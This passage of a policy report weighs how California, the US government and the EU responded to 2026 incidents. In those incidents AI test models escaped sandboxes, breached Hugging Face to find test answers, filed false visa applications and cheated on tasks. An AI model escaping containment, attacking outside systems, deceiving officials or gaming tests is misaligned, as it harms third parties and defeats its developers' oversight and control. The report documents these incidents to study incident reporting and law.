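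In July Wiener told KQED that he still thought SB 53, the compromise bill, was strong. By September he thought losing the original bill, SB 1047, had been a mistake. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach because an incident could become reportable under it in several ways. He also said that people who had dismissed the risks as science fiction had been wrong. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's original bill, also called the veto a mistake. Both men have an interest in defending their first drafts, and Wiener was running for Congress at the time. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they had no regrets, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation.

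Wiener is probably right about reporting. SB 1047's test did not depend on injury or deception, and models that attack a company against their developer's wishes are doing something no user requested. It is harder to show that the bill would have prevented the breach. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argued that mandatory audits and other precautions could have helped prevent such losses of control. An auditor might have noticed weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment, but the models exploited a flaw nobody knew about.

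### The case for a high threshold

Supporters of a high threshold can point out that AI models often misbehave in tests. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, in one case by submitting a screenshot of a fake web app instead of updating the real one. If a developer had to report every such attempt, a small state office would receive thousands of reports and could easily miss the important ones.

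A low threshold could also discourage safety research. Researchers deliberately test models in situations likely to produce deception so that they can find the problem before release. A company that had to report every deception it found this way might run fewer tests, or easier ones. Arnold and Llerena, who want wider reporting, acknowledge that a company has a reason to do a risk assessment badly, or not at all, if the duty to report arises only from that assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for it. Short deadlines also take staff away from containing an incident.

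These are good reasons to exclude cheating inside a test, but much weaker reasons to exclude the Hugging Face breach, which affected an outside company that had not agreed to take part. A rule limited to unauthorised entry into outsiders' systems would have produced only a handful of reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the summer of 2026. Even if OpenAI had reported all 19 cases it later published, an office could have read them in a few days. That figure is only a rough guide, since OpenAI chose which cases to publish and other developers may have had many more.

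The burden on research would also have been small. The required report is a few sentences long, and California keeps it out of its public records. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice first and a fuller account once the company has dealt with the incident, which would address the concern about staff time. A company would still have an incentive not to look for bad behaviour, but that would not have kept this breach secret, because Hugging Face detected it independently.

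The milder OpenAI case, in which a model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, is harder to write a rule for because the model apparently did not break into anyone's systems. A rule based on harm to outsiders would miss this case, which may have been a useful warning, while a rule covering every escape from a test environment would also include many trivial events. Aviation and other industries have had to make similar decisions about which near misses to report.

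Perhaps the best defence of California's threshold is that the public learned about the breach anyway. Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later, and outside researchers from METR and Redwood investigated. But OpenAI set the limits of that investigation. It had noticed irregular activity in May, yet it confined the researchers to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Voluntary disclosure can also fail altogether, as in the German website case, which became public about four months later through journalists.

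The threshold also conflicts with the purpose of the law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks while lawmakers are still unsure how to act. A duty that mostly begins after death or injury produces that evidence late, when the harm is usually already public. Arnold and Llerena identified a different flaw in the deception clause. A developer must report only if a model deceived it and the event showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but officials often cannot judge either point without the facts a report would contain.

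In August OpenAI, which had opposed both of Wiener's bills, asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026).

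## What governments changed after the 2026 agent incidents

By early December 2026 California had passed two laws on AI auditors and published a list of proposals, but it had not changed the reporting duty in SB 53. The US government announced its own reporting duty without citing any statute. The European Commission did not change any legal text, but it began to use enforcement powers it had gained in August.

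### What OpenAI asked California to change

OpenAI's global affairs team asked for changes to SB 53 in a LinkedIn post on 21 August. The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor their models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity at every stage of development. Constantin reported that OpenAI was the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the law. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of agent hacks on 3 August.

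OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face breach would easily meet this definition, which requires no death, injury or billion-dollar loss. But the definition covers only attacks on third parties, so it would exclude a model that left its sandbox and posted to a public website, or one that falsified its own activity logs. The request also concentrated on monitoring, which helps a company notice an escape, but the state would learn of the escape only if the reporting duty also expanded.

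The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and legislators did not amend SB 53 before the session ended, so the request binds nobody. OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor its models during training without a law requiring it. The company did pause reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and it kept its largest planned run on hold.

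### Two laws on auditors

On 9 September Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent verification organisations, which assess AI models and systems. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) quoted Newsom as saying that "recent incidents reinforce what California has long recognized" about the need for safeguards.

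Both bills were much older than the incidents. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2025) dates SB 813 to 21 February 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) analysed the second bill for a hearing on 1 July 2025, a year before the breach. Fathom, an AI policy organisation, sponsored SB 813. According to a California State Assembly analysis, AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it. The analysis described the verification organisations as "effectively super-auditors".

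Neither law makes an AI company hire an auditor (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans*, 2026), so StateScoop's description of them as "audit requirements" is misleading. The new standards apply to the auditors, so their practical effect depends on other laws that require audits. Adam's Law will require audits of chatbot companies, and AB 1405's standards would presumably apply to those audits. California does not require audits of frontier developers, but the law that Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed in July requires an independent audit of the major ones every year.

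Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027 under the usual rule. The state must then certify organisations and enrol auditors before anyone can use them, and Newsom soon told officials to hurry.

### From the executive order to the November proposals

Newsom's order of 18 September gave the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Emergency Services until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances `Kill Switch'* (2026) lists the ideas they had to consider:

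- an emergency shut-off, or "kill switch", for frontier models, which an independent organisation might check regularly;
- outside verifiers who would work on site at frontier companies;
- independent checks of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file;
- a wider definition of "critical safety incident" that includes loss of control.

The last idea deals directly with the gap the breach exposed. The others would do more to prevent an escape or stop one quickly. Most of the ideas were in SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

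The breach was one of several changes since the veto. In early September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill all humans". Several industry leaders then endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for slower development. Newsom is also a likely presidential candidate in 2028, and the order let him contrast himself with President Trump, who called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy".

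The order binds only state agencies. On 23 September Newsom named four people to advise them, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). They were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on the design of AI regulation; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute. The group had less than eight weeks to give its advice, and Goldman thought the hardest questions were who verifies a lab's safety claims and whether anyone can reliably shut a model down.

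The state published the resulting recommendations on 18 November. Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards for AI companies, which now largely write their own. Companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, report more kinds of incident, and prepare verified procedures for containing a model and shutting it down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

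Some of the proposals went well beyond the list in the order. A state power to shut down a model is much stronger than a company's duty to build a shutdown switch. According to the Governor of California, the baseline standards would apply to all AI developers, whereas SB 53 applies only to those with frontier models. The proposals also include a power to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The cap addresses a different danger from the July breach, in which models attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to a test. It may still be wise, but the breach is weak evidence for it.

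None of the proposals is law. Newsom floated the idea of a special legislative session in September, but the proposals are more likely to become law under his successor. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). An ordinary bill that he signed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to make it take effect immediately.

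| Step in California | Whom it binds now | When AI companies would have new duties | Older than July 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's request, 21 August | Nobody | No date | The request is new, but SB 1047 also dealt with models before release |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, 9 September | State agencies; auditors and verifiers that take part, once the laws take effect | Only if another law requires an audit | Yes, both bills date from early 2025 |
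| Executive order, 18 September | State agencies | No date | Mostly, since SB 1047 had similar provisions |
| Expert group, 23 September | Nobody | No date | No |
| Proposals, 18 November | Nobody | January 2028 for an ordinary bill, earlier for an urgent one | Partly |

### The call for agreed pacing

On 4 September, legislators from California, Illinois and New York issued a joint statement about the speed of AI development. *AI Regulation Push Demands Verified Development Pacing* (Mills, 2026) describes their plan, the "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". AI developers would negotiate a shared pace with policymakers, and independent organisations would check that developers kept to it. Developers would also report "misalignment incidents" under a common standard.

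The statement is a request, and Mills noted that state governments currently lack the authority to impose such a pace. Anthropic, in its assessment of its own incidents, supported "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development". But such an agreement depends on every company taking part. For this reason, a Google DeepMind employee quoted by Constantin doubted that voluntary restraint could work and asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" Rival companies that agree to slow down may also violate antitrust law, which gives them a reason to want government involved.

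New York may be able to widen its reporting rules without amending the RAISE Act, because its new office can add requirements by regulation. Illinois's audit requirement already covers one of the measures California is now considering. But if California widened its definition of a reportable incident, the law in Illinois would not change.

### The visa applications and the federal reporting order

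Until October the US federal government relied on voluntary measures for frontier models. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asked some developers to let the government review their frontier models for 30 days before release. He had put off signing a broader version in May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and others in the industry (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Companies could choose whether to take part in the June reviews (JURIST, 2026, *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*), and the order required no licence or advance approval. In September Trump also signed an accord with AI chief executives, which he called "morally binding".

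On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had applied for 20 non-immigrant visas, one in May and 19 in August. It used the public form on the department's website. Nobody processed the applications, and a department official said the model had not hacked or compromised any of the department's systems. Police in Philadelphia also said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September.

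The next day the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI, wrote that companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) were the first to publish the statement, in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Officials said the requirement applied to all AI companies. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called it a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the firms.

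The legal basis for the requirement is weak. The statement cites no statute. It refers to a memorandum of understanding with the frontier labs, the government's responsibility to protect its own systems, and "a critical national security obligation". In American law the executive branch normally needs authority from Congress or the constitution to impose a duty on a private company. National security can justify using that authority but cannot replace it. A memorandum can bind only the companies that signed it. This one appears to be the September accord, and if so, Trump's description suggests that it does not legally bind even them.

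The Defense Production Act, a statute on industry and national defence, might have given the administration a firmer legal basis. President Biden used it in his 2023 order on AI to make developers report safety test results. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the task force did not invoke the Act.

The statement also leaves out most of what a company would need to comply. It does not define an incident, name an office to receive reports or set any deadline except "immediately". Curi and colleagues noted that it was unclear about the penalties for not reporting. A company could reasonably conclude that it had to report every minor test failure, or that it had no enforceable duty at all.

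Companies may comply anyway, because the people who signed the statement have other power over them. One signer, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which might bring a deception case against a company that publicly promised to report incidents and then hid one. Another, Emil Michael, is an undersecretary at the Pentagon, a large buyer of technology. This pressure is weaker on a company that has no federal contracts and has made no public promises.

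The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. The members did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They agreed to commission a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. Michael took on the job of building a system to receive companies' reports, which did not exist when the administration announced the reporting duty.

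Even so, the federal demand covers incidents that narrower rules miss, such as the false visa applications. They injured nobody, and the model submitted them through a public form without bypassing any security controls. SB 53 would probably not have required a report, and neither would a rule based on OpenAI's definition. Yet officials would want to know that a model had filed false applications with a government, especially if a later model does it thousands of times.

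The administration made this demand in October, after its own website had been a target, rather than in July, when the victim was Hugging Face. That timing does not prove the visa applications were decisive, because the companies had disclosed many other incidents in the weeks before. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* lists the rogue behaviour of advanced models among the developments that led the administration to rethink its hands-off policy.

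### The European Union's first test of its enforcement powers

The European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Reuters, 2026). The next day its AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites a Euronews article.

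Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the first requests on 9 October without naming any company. She said they had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, external evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had attacked any organisations based in the EU.

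On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent both companies requests and was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A fine could reach 3% of a company's annual sales.

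The companies' best defence is probably the Act's exemption for research. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both companies' models escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent inside another company's servers is operating in the real world, but nobody had planned a real-world test.

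People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption is a weaker defence against this theory for a model already on sale than for the unreleased OpenAI model. A developer must assess and reduce the risks of a model on sale, and evidence from a test may show that the developer did this badly. A case about the companies' current precautions would avoid a dispute over whether the Commission may impose fines for events in July, before its powers began.

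If the Commission opens a case, the change will be in enforcement, because the law already contained the relevant duties before the incidents. The case may take a long time, judging by the Grok investigation under the Digital Services Act. But through its requests for information, the Commission can already demand facts about an event without first deciding whether the company should have reported it, which California cannot do.

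Britain and South Korea have fewer relevant legal powers. The UK's new power over AI services covers illegal content and certain crimes, but not how a lab contains its models. On 2 September the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, published guidance on the controls around AI models. Mills reported that the regulator also pressed firms on their resilience to AI that finds software flaws. This may help banks defend themselves, but it puts no duty on agent developers.

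South Korea's AI Basic Act comes closer because it sets risk and emergency-planning duties for the largest systems, but the science ministry's grace period on fines lasts until at least January 2027.

### Proposals on liability

Some legislators want to make it easier for the victims of an AI agent to sue its developer. In October Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft "CLAIM Act" that would help third parties sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). In the European Parliament, Socialists and Greens called for the return of AI liability rules that the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025. One Green member wanted the rules to cover testing and development too. Kokalari, the centre-right member who helped negotiate the AI Act's amendment, replied that the Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over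 AI liability rules*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

### Fragmented rules and self-interested advice

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI separately. The usual argument for stopping them is that a company cannot reasonably follow many different sets of rules. If California alone widened its definition of a critical safety incident, the definition would no longer match those of New York and Illinois, and developers would have to check each event against different tests.

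OpenAI proposes what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states would adopt compatible protections while Congress debates, and these would eventually become the national standard. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said this "seems kinda like normal federalism to me". Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum that states may exceed. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, also wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and hopes for one in early 2027.

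Differences between state laws are a weak objection to wider reporting. A company can send the same account of an incident to three offices with little extra work, and it can comply with a broad definition in one state and a narrow one in another. These differences are a stronger objection to the shutdown power and the cap on self-improvement. A model serves users far outside California, so one state's order could affect all of them, and two states could disagree about whether the danger was real. Both measures would fit better in a national law, but Congress has not passed one, and waiting for it leaves nobody with the power to act.

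Critics also suspect OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI company AI Squared, said that monitoring during development would raise costs for smaller developers and could create a regulatory "moat" around established ones (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI made a similar point in 2025, when it was arguing for fewer state rules and wrote to Newsom that "large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". OpenAI says the new safeguards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

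Kimura accepted that the protections might be necessary. If legislators applied the monitoring duty only to companies above SB 53's existing $500 million revenue threshold, start-ups would not have to pay for it. The November proposal for standards that apply to all AI developers poses a greater risk to small companies, and OpenAI did not write it.

Calvin criticised OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 but welcomed the request. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers, and that it helps when OpenAI tells them so. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, criticised the industry more harshly: "You can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails."

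Legislators should listen to a company that has just had an accident, because it knows the most about how the accident happened, but they should be more careful about its definitions. OpenAI's wording accurately describes its own most famous incident but would leave out some of the behaviour that companies disclosed in the following weeks. The September order's reference to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" is broader, and legislators will have to decide in 2027 which of those incidents a developer must report.

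## Do the new rules follow the harm?

The speed of a response is a poor guide to how serious the incident was. In October 2026 the US government demanded incident reports from AI companies one day after it learned that a model had filed 20 false visa applications, which injured nobody. After the first lawsuit over a teenager's death, New York took seven months to pass the first chatbot law, and California took a year to pass its own. Better questions are how much harm people documented, whether the new rule addresses the cause, whether it would cover a likely variant of the incident, and whether anyone has yet been held accountable for breaking it.

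### The cases side by side

| Incident and response | Harm documented | Reaches the cause? | Reaches a likely variant? | Anyone held to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram deepfakes: South Korea's 2024 offences | Serious and widespread | Partly | Yes | Probably |
| Grok images: EU ban | Serious and widespread | Partly | Mostly | No |
| Grok images: British offences, removal duty and power over AI services | Serious and widespread | Partly | Partly | Not known |
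| Grok images: South Korea's notice to X | Serious and widespread | No | No | No |
| Teenagers' deaths: 2026 chatbot laws in California and New York | Deaths, but few known cases and a disputed cause | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Hugging Face breach: California's new laws and proposals | Limited | No | No | No |
| Hugging Face breach: EU requests for information | Limited | Possibly | Possibly | Not yet |
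| False visa applications: US reporting demand | No injury or breach | Partly | Yes, on paper | No |

South Korea's offences apply to users but not to the services that generate the images. They would still apply if users moved to another app. Prosecutors have probably used them, although the police figures do not separate the new offences from the older ones.

The EU ban would cover the most likely variant of the harm, another company's image tool with weak filters, but it would not cover bikini pictures. Authorities have had only a few days to enforce it.

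Britain's new offences cover users and dedicated nudification apps, but Ofcom still has no rules on illegal content for other general chatbots that make such images in private. South Korea's notice to X created no rule.

The chatbot laws closely match what the families allege, but they would not protect a 19-year-old having the same conversation. The laws' main duties start in 2027.

California has passed nothing since July that would require developers to report a similar breach or contain their models better. The European Commission is relying on duties already in the AI Act, which may not apply because of the research exemption. The US demand for reports is vague enough to cover almost any incident, but officials would only learn what had happened.

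Most of the new duties on AI companies are untested, so the table can compare what the rules cover but not what they prevent. Authorities have found it easier to act against individuals and small websites. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists two cases against men in New Jersey and Texas under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 US federal law against publishing intimate images without consent. In September 2026, New York authorities shut down 12 websites with deepfake pornography of about 1,200 people, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

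### What the incident databases count

Three public trackers are the usual sources on how often AI causes harm. The AI Incident Database (AIID) indexes harms and near harms from AI systems in use. Contributors submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors decide which describe a distinct incident. By mid-November 2026, its highest entry number was 1828.

The OECD's monitor uses language models to automatically sort summaries of news events into incidents, which caused harm; hazards, which plausibly could; and unrelated stories (*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*). In mid-September 2026, it listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards. A hazard can be just a warning. For example, one entry is a television interview in which Anthropic's chief executive said that AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet. Two other entries, both dated 12 September,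 appear to describe the same call by AI executives for slower development.

The third tracker, from MIT, takes its incidents from the AIID, so it misses any that the AIID misses. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* uses a language model to label 1,600 AIID incidents by risk, cause and severity. The labels are uncertain. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

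Deliberate misuse is the largest category in MIT's data. An older version of the data, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, gives exact figures. It attributed 426 incidents, or 35% of the total, to malicious actors, and 329 of those were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also found that fraud's share of incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

The AIID's own groupings are similar. Of the 148 entries it added between May and July 2026, 27 dealt with scams and impersonation, 25 with political manipulation, 19 with errors in court filings and other formal records, and 18 with robots, vehicles and other physical systems. Synthetic sexual images and misuse of people's identity or private data had 12 entries each, chatbot harms and AI agents had 11 each, public-sector decisions had eight, and employment and pricing had five. The OECD's monitor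 gives no comparable totals by type, but the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) tracks the share of coverage given to each of 14 themes.

These numbers reflect reporting as much as harm. Atherton, who compiled the AIID's list, warned against reading it as a measure of frequency and gave Kosovo as an example. After noticing reports of AI-made videos around an election there, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases. As a result, 14 of the 25 political entries concern Kosovo.

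*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into an incident database as a series of filters. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record the case and report it. The people running the database must then pick up the report and decide that it is in scope. If half the cases reaching each of these six filters passed it, the database would contain one case in 64.

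The filters favour sudden, dramatic harm to English speakers who can complain publicly. Slow, scattered harm is less likely to get through them, as when a credit-scoring model penalises people in certain postcodes until the lender quietly replaces it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, makes the same point about emotional dependency, which rarely produces a distinct event to report. Databases also cover large companies in the English-speaking world more fully than others, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026).

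Press coverage also distorts trends. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that the number of incidents in the AIID rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. But public interest in AI grew in those years too, and more interest produces more reports even if the harm stays the same. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points to an opposite effect later, when AI becomes routine and journalists stop covering individual failures.

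Counts are much more useful where the law requires companies to report incidents. The US road safety agency requires reports of certain crashes involving self-driving vehicles. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 relevant crashes for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, and estimated that the distance these vehicles drove rose from 57 million miles to 187 million. The number of crashes nearly doubled, but crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The data on deepfake scams and on AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms were too poor for them to estimate a similar trend.

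### Common harms that changed little

Sexual images and chatbot harms together made up 23 of the AIID's 148 new entries, and both led to new laws. Scams alone made up 27, but led to no comparable legal change in the EU, Britain, South Korea or the US states that changed their chatbot and frontier AI laws after incidents.

In one case in the AI Incident Database, prosecutors in Taipei charged 57 people over a romance scam that used voice-cloning software to take at least NT$900 million (about $28 million) from more than 20,000 victims. The database counts this case as a single entry, so it may understate the scale of fraud, even though fraud is its largest group.

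Lawmakers can reasonably argue that fraud is already a crime whatever tool the fraudster uses, and the Taipei prosecutors did not need an AI law. But that does not explain why lawmakers treated sexual images differently. Sharing intimate deepfakes was already a crime in Britain, and Parliament still made it an offence to supply the tools for making them.

A better explanation is that a nudification app has almost no lawful use, whereas a ban on the tools of fraud would also block the many lawful uses of voice cloning and video generation. One well-known company was also behind the Grok images. Scammers are usually anonymous and often abroad, which makes it hard for legislators to decide who a new duty should bind.

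The data do not show that wrongful automated decisions are frequent. Public-sector decisions, employment and pricing accounted for only 13 of the 148 entries, and some of those concerned other problems, such as data privacy. But the filters would produce a low count even if the harm were common, because rejected applicants seldom learn that software made the decision. Police in Maryland arrested a woman in 2021 after a false facial recognition match, but the case entered the database only in 2026. Another new entry covers more than 8,000 people whom the chat service Discord wrongly banned.

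The MIT AI Risk Initiative labels about 26% of the incidents as involving AI that would count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, and 5% as involving prohibited uses. The same EU regulation postponed the duties for high-risk AI and added new prohibited uses. This comparison is suggestive at best. In MIT's June test, four of the eight language models initially agreed with the experts on this label less often than chance would predict, and the label does not show whether the postponed duties would have prevented any of the incidents.

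A mismatch between the new laws and the incident counts doesn't prove that lawmakers chose the wrong problems, because a $2,000 scam and a death each count as one entry. The databases may also badly undercount the harms that did lead to new laws. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that, when American users sought support, chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025.

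The estimate relies on OpenAI's figures for its own users, which the researchers extended to other companies' chatbots. Most of the conversations were also far less serious than the ones in the lawsuits, but the estimate is still good evidence that the chatbot laws address a common problem that the press rarely sees. The rate also matters, because the number of such conversations with users seeking support roughly tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, while the share that went badly fell from about 60% to 33%. States were tightening the law while chatbots were becoming safer per conversation, but the total number of bad conversations was still rising.

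The distortion view is therefore only partly right about these cases. Vivid incidents drew attention to sexual images and young users, and away from fraud. But the chatbot laws addressed a harm that seems much larger than the few cases that made it widely known.

### Colorado changed its law without an incident

In May 2024, Colorado passed the first US law with broad duties for developers and users of high-risk AI. The law, SB 205, dealt with harms that databases tend to miss, such as discrimination by software that screens job applicants or sets loan terms. It was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators postponed it to 30 June, as Lowenstein Sandler explains, and replaced it before that date.

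*Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) attributes the replacement of SB 205 to months of legal and political pressure, and mentions no AI incident. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that singled out SB 205 as excessive regulation. A large AI developer challenged the law in federal court in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on the developer's side. The court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, SB 189, on 14 May.

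The court case does not fully explain the revision, which had begun earlier. The Colorado House Democrats credited many of its provisions to the governor's task force, which had worked for six months to balance the interests of businesses and consumers. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the first "pretty aggressive" and said he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time" (CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026)).

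SB 189 removes the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and the requirements for risk management programmes and yearly impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people when software will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision is unfavourable, the company must explain the software's role, let the person correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, offer a review by a human with the authority to change the result. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

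SB 205 covered systems that infer something from data. The new law, SB 189, can also cover software that only checks whether an answer falls within a set range. But the overall focus has shifted from preventing unfair decisions to helping people contest them afterwards, and a person who never suspects a problem is unlikely to ask for a review.

Colorado's SB 205 never took effect, so no incident could have shown whether it worked. A widely known victim of a faulty hiring tool might have made the law harder to weaken, although that is speculation. Colorado shows that industry pressure, litigation and federal politics can matter more than incidents in changing AI laws. The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties and South Korea's recent changes to its AI Basic Act also had causes other than incidents. Most of these changes loosened or delayed the rules, or promoted the industry, whereas changes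 after incidents mostly tightened them. Exceptions to this pattern include California's auditor laws and Britain's plan to ban nudification tools, which both predate the incidents.

### If most of the harm comes from rare events

Counting incidents is a good way to set priorities only if the many small ones account for most of the harm. In some fields they don't. A few earthquakes, for example, do far more damage than thousands of tremors.

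The Pareto distribution is a simple model of this pattern. If the smallest incident has a harm of 1, the share of incidents with harm above K is K^(-a). The lower the exponent a, the more likely very large incidents are.

The average harm per incident is finite only if a is above 1. In that case, events larger than K account for a share K^(1-a) of expected harm. To calculate this share, we multiply each level of harm x by its probability density, a·x^(-a-1), and integrate. Integrating from 1 upwards gives the average harm per incident, a/(a-1). Integrating from K upwards gives a/(a-1) × K^(1-a), and dividing this by the average gives the share.

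The table applies this to events more than 100 times as harmful as the smallest.

| Exponent a | Average harm per incident | Share of incidents above 100 | Share of expected harm they carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 | 0.4% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

With an exponent of 3, governments can learn nearly everything they need from ordinary incidents. They should find the most common failures, starting perhaps with fraud, and correct them one at a time. Waiting for evidence does little harm, because the next incident will probably resemble the previous ones.

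With an exponent of 1.2, a rule that prevented every incident below 100 would still leave 40% of the expected harm. A small incident would then matter mainly as a warning about a larger one. The Hugging Face breach did limited damage, but it might deserve more attention than hundreds of scams because models that escape their developer's control could do much more damage in another setting. A rule that banned only a repeat of that breach would do little to prevent those larger incidents.

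Nobody knows the exponent for AI harms. Estimating it would require a record of how much harm each incident did, on a common scale, and even MIT's two experts often disagreed about severity. The databases are also biased in both directions. Journalists overlook minor incidents, which makes large ones look more common than they are, but they also overlook slow harms that may add up to something very large. There may be no single exponent, since a tool that makes fake images and an agent that can break into computers fail in different ways. More capable models could also do kinds of damage not seen in any past incident.

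The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is weak evidence for a high exponent. If the exponent were 1.2 and the 1,828 numbered entries in the AIID were independent draws from the distribution, there would still be a 97% chance that none of them exceeded 10,000 times the smallest harm. Yet events above that size would account for 16% of the expected total harm. If AI harms do follow this pattern, lawmakers who wait for proof will probably not get it until a disaster has happened.

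## Preparing law for AI failures that have not yet happened

The correction, distortion and occasion views describe what lawmakers do after an incident. The anticipation view concerns what they should do before one. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some AI failures may be too large, or too hard to reverse, for anyone to learn from them afterwards.
2. Smaller incidents do not reliably come first, and those that do may not resemble the large failure.
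3. Making law takes months at best.
4. Rules for severe failures must therefore exist before the first one occurs.

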